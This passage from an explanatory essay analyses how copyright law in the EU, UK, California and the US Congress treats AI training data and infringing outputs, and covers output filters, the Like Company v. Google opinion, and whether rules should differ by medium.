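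If the developer loosens the image-matching filter to try to catch the character in sample E, it will probably start blocking sample D, because two pictures of a knight at sunset may be more alike overall than two pictures of the same character in different scenes. Even a strict setting could block a lawful new photograph of the vodka bottle in *Ets-Hokin*.

The character classifier only recognizes characters on its list. It could also block the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse, which is free to use in the United States, or a picture requested by an artist who works for Disney. The text filter makes similar mistakes if its index includes old works or statutes, which people may quote at any length.

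None of the six samples is wrongly blocked, but even a low error rate produces many mistakes in a popular product. Suppose users generate a million pictures a day, 1,000 of which infringe someone's rights in a character. A classifier that blocks 95% of the infringing pictures and 1% of the rest would stop 950 infringing pictures and 9,990 lawful ones, so more than nine out of ten blocked pictures would be lawful.

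Such errors help explain why COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, objected to an early draft of the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers. It argued that the draft would effectively have required output filters and threatened users' rights. A developer could reduce the harm by letting users appeal or by checking doubtful outputs a second time. For sample C, that check might compare the summary's events with the novel's, but it would also flag many ordinary book reviews.

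### The EU's rules on training data

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive contains the text-and-data-mining exception and its opt-out. Article 53 of the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) states that the enforcement powers of the Commission's AI Office start in August 2026.

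The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers disclose the types of data they used, such as text, images and video, and the amount of each. They also identify large public datasets, describe their web crawlers and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

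A developer that scraped a million domains would therefore list 100,000 of them. A national newspaper could probably find its own site on the list. A photographer might find a stock agency there but could not tell which of the agency's pictures the developer used. An illustrator with a small website would be unlikely to find it listed.

The Code of Practice is voluntary, and its copyright chapter gives developers a way to show that they meet the policy duty. Companies that sign it commit to:

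1. respect paywalls and similar barriers when crawling;
2. exclude websites that European courts or authorities recognize as persistent, commercial-scale infringers;
3. follow robots.txt and other suitable opt-out protocols;
4. take proportionate technical measures against infringing outputs, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms;
5. give copyright owners a way to complain.

The third commitment currently favours owners with their own websites. The chapter names only one protocol, robots.txt, and officials are still trying to agree on a list of others. The Disruptive Competition Project reports that participants disagreed at a workshop in June 2026 and that the Commission delayed the next one.

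The commitment on outputs covers models that "reproduce training content" in an infringing way. This wording fits a copied passage or photograph well. It also seems to cover a new picture of Mario, because the picture reproduces the protected appearance that the training pictures share, although a developer might argue that it reproduces no particular item in the training data. A developer that installed only a text filter and a near-duplicate filter would do little to prevent pictures like this, which are one of the most likely kinds of infringement.

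### *Like Company v. Google*

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet decided *Like Company v. Google*, its first case on generative AI. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges independently, gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026.

Like Company publishes Hungarian news websites, one of which reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article, it described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The article mentioned no such pool, and one of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

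The company relies on an EU right that lets press publishers control some online uses of their publications, rather than on copyright in the article. In Szpunar's view, this right does not cover the facts in an article. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release about the opinion, a chatbot's answer can infringe if it recognizably reuses enough of the article's form of expression that the reader no longer needs the original. Bypassing a paywall to retrieve the article can also infringe.

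Paraphrasing would not automatically protect Google, but Rijo reports that Szpunar thinks the dolphin summary probably does not infringe. Oddly, an answer full of invented details is less likely to infringe under this test because it repeats less of the article.

Szpunar's test for answers combines two questions that American courts usually ask separately: whether the output took protected expression, and whether it replaces the original. The test works well for a short news story, since a close retelling may do both. But a chatbot could copy several paragraphs of a long investigation and still leave readers with good reason to read the rest. The publisher might then do better with an ordinary copyright claim, because *Infopaq* allows even an eleven-word extract to be protected.

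The opinion would make Google responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent to its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent them. At the hearing in March, Google's lawyer accepted that a statistical system cannot completely rule out reproducing existing text, Hong reported for Courthouse News. Under that test, a developer with a reasonable filter would be in a much better position than one with no filter, even if a few copied answers got through.

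Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles, but he still concluded that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training. The Munich court in *GEMA* had applied the exception only to building the dataset. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar would not allow developers to use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites. Szpunar warns in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

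An exception with an opt-out is supposed to let owners refuse and then negotiate a price. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that no competition authority has found that news publishers can bargain this way. The objection is strongest for small publishers that depend on Google for readers, because they may be too worried about losing traffic to use a legal right to refuse.

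### The UK, California and Congress

The UK government once preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Most respondents to its consultation rejected the idea, and in March 2026 the government dropped it as its preferred option. It plans to collect more evidence before changing the law and does not intend to intervene in licensing for now. Copying protected works in the UK for commercial AI training therefore still requires a licence, as Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains. This rule has limited effect because developers can train models in other countries.

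As one alternative, the UK Government is considering an exception limited to purposes such as scientific research. It would divide uses by purpose instead of medium. A researcher could analyze articles or X-rays under the same rule, while a company training a commercial image generator would still need a licence.

California has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets since January 2026. They must state the datasets' sources or owners, whether the data includes copyrighted material, and whether they bought or licensed it. The answer about copyright is not very informative, because copyright covers most recent photographs and articles, so nearly every developer of a large model should answer yes.

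The TRAIN Act, a bill that Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would help copyright owners find out whether particular works were used for training. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could obtain a subpoena for the relevant records. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. Such a subpoena would be much more useful to a photographer than a list of domains, though the photographer would first need some reason to suspect the developer.

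| Rule or proposal | Does it treat media alike? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU opt-out | Yes | The right should be the same, but pictures need signals that follow each copy |
| AI Act copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| EU training summary | Mostly; it reports the amount of each medium but lists websites by domain | Picture owners also need a way to search by image |
| Code of Practice on outputs | Yes | The duty should be the same, with separate tests for passages, near-duplicates and characters |
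| EU press publishers' right | No; it covers press publications, including pictures in them | The case for it rests on publishers' investment, which picture agencies also make |
| UK licence requirement | Yes | Yes |
| California disclosure law | Yes | Yes, but it needs more detail for every medium |
| TRAIN Act | Yes | Yes, because each request starts from a particular work |

### Whether to set rules by medium

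The best argument for uniform rules is that developers copy whole works in every medium, so it would be strange to require permission for an article but not for a photograph. The media are also hard to separate. A comic strip contains words and drawings, a web page may contain text, photographs and video, and many models handle all of these media. If the law were stricter about text, a developer could convert pages to pictures before training and argue that the looser rule for images applied.

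A rule that favoured one medium would also protect the wrong works. Giving images more protection than text would help the owner of a standard photograph of a car more than a poet, even though the poem contains far more of its author's invention.

The argument for separate rules is that the same rule can affect text and images very unequally. A newspaper can update robots.txt in a few minutes, but a photographer may have to contact 40 websites. A 50-token limit is easy to measure in text but meaningless for a picture. If regulators only require "appropriate" measures, developers have an incentive to choose the cheapest, which work best on exact copies of text.

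These arguments are compatible if every developer has the same duties but the tests for compliance vary with the type of copying. The law could require all developers to obtain works lawfully, honour opt-outs and prevent infringing outputs. A regulator could then test compliance separately for long passages, near-duplicate pictures and recognizable characters. Characters need their own test in every medium because a model can put them in a story or video as well as a drawing.

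Testing for characters would require a list of them, which the studios could easily supply. Independent illustrators would need to be able to add theirs just as easily, or the test would mostly protect owners who can already afford to sue.
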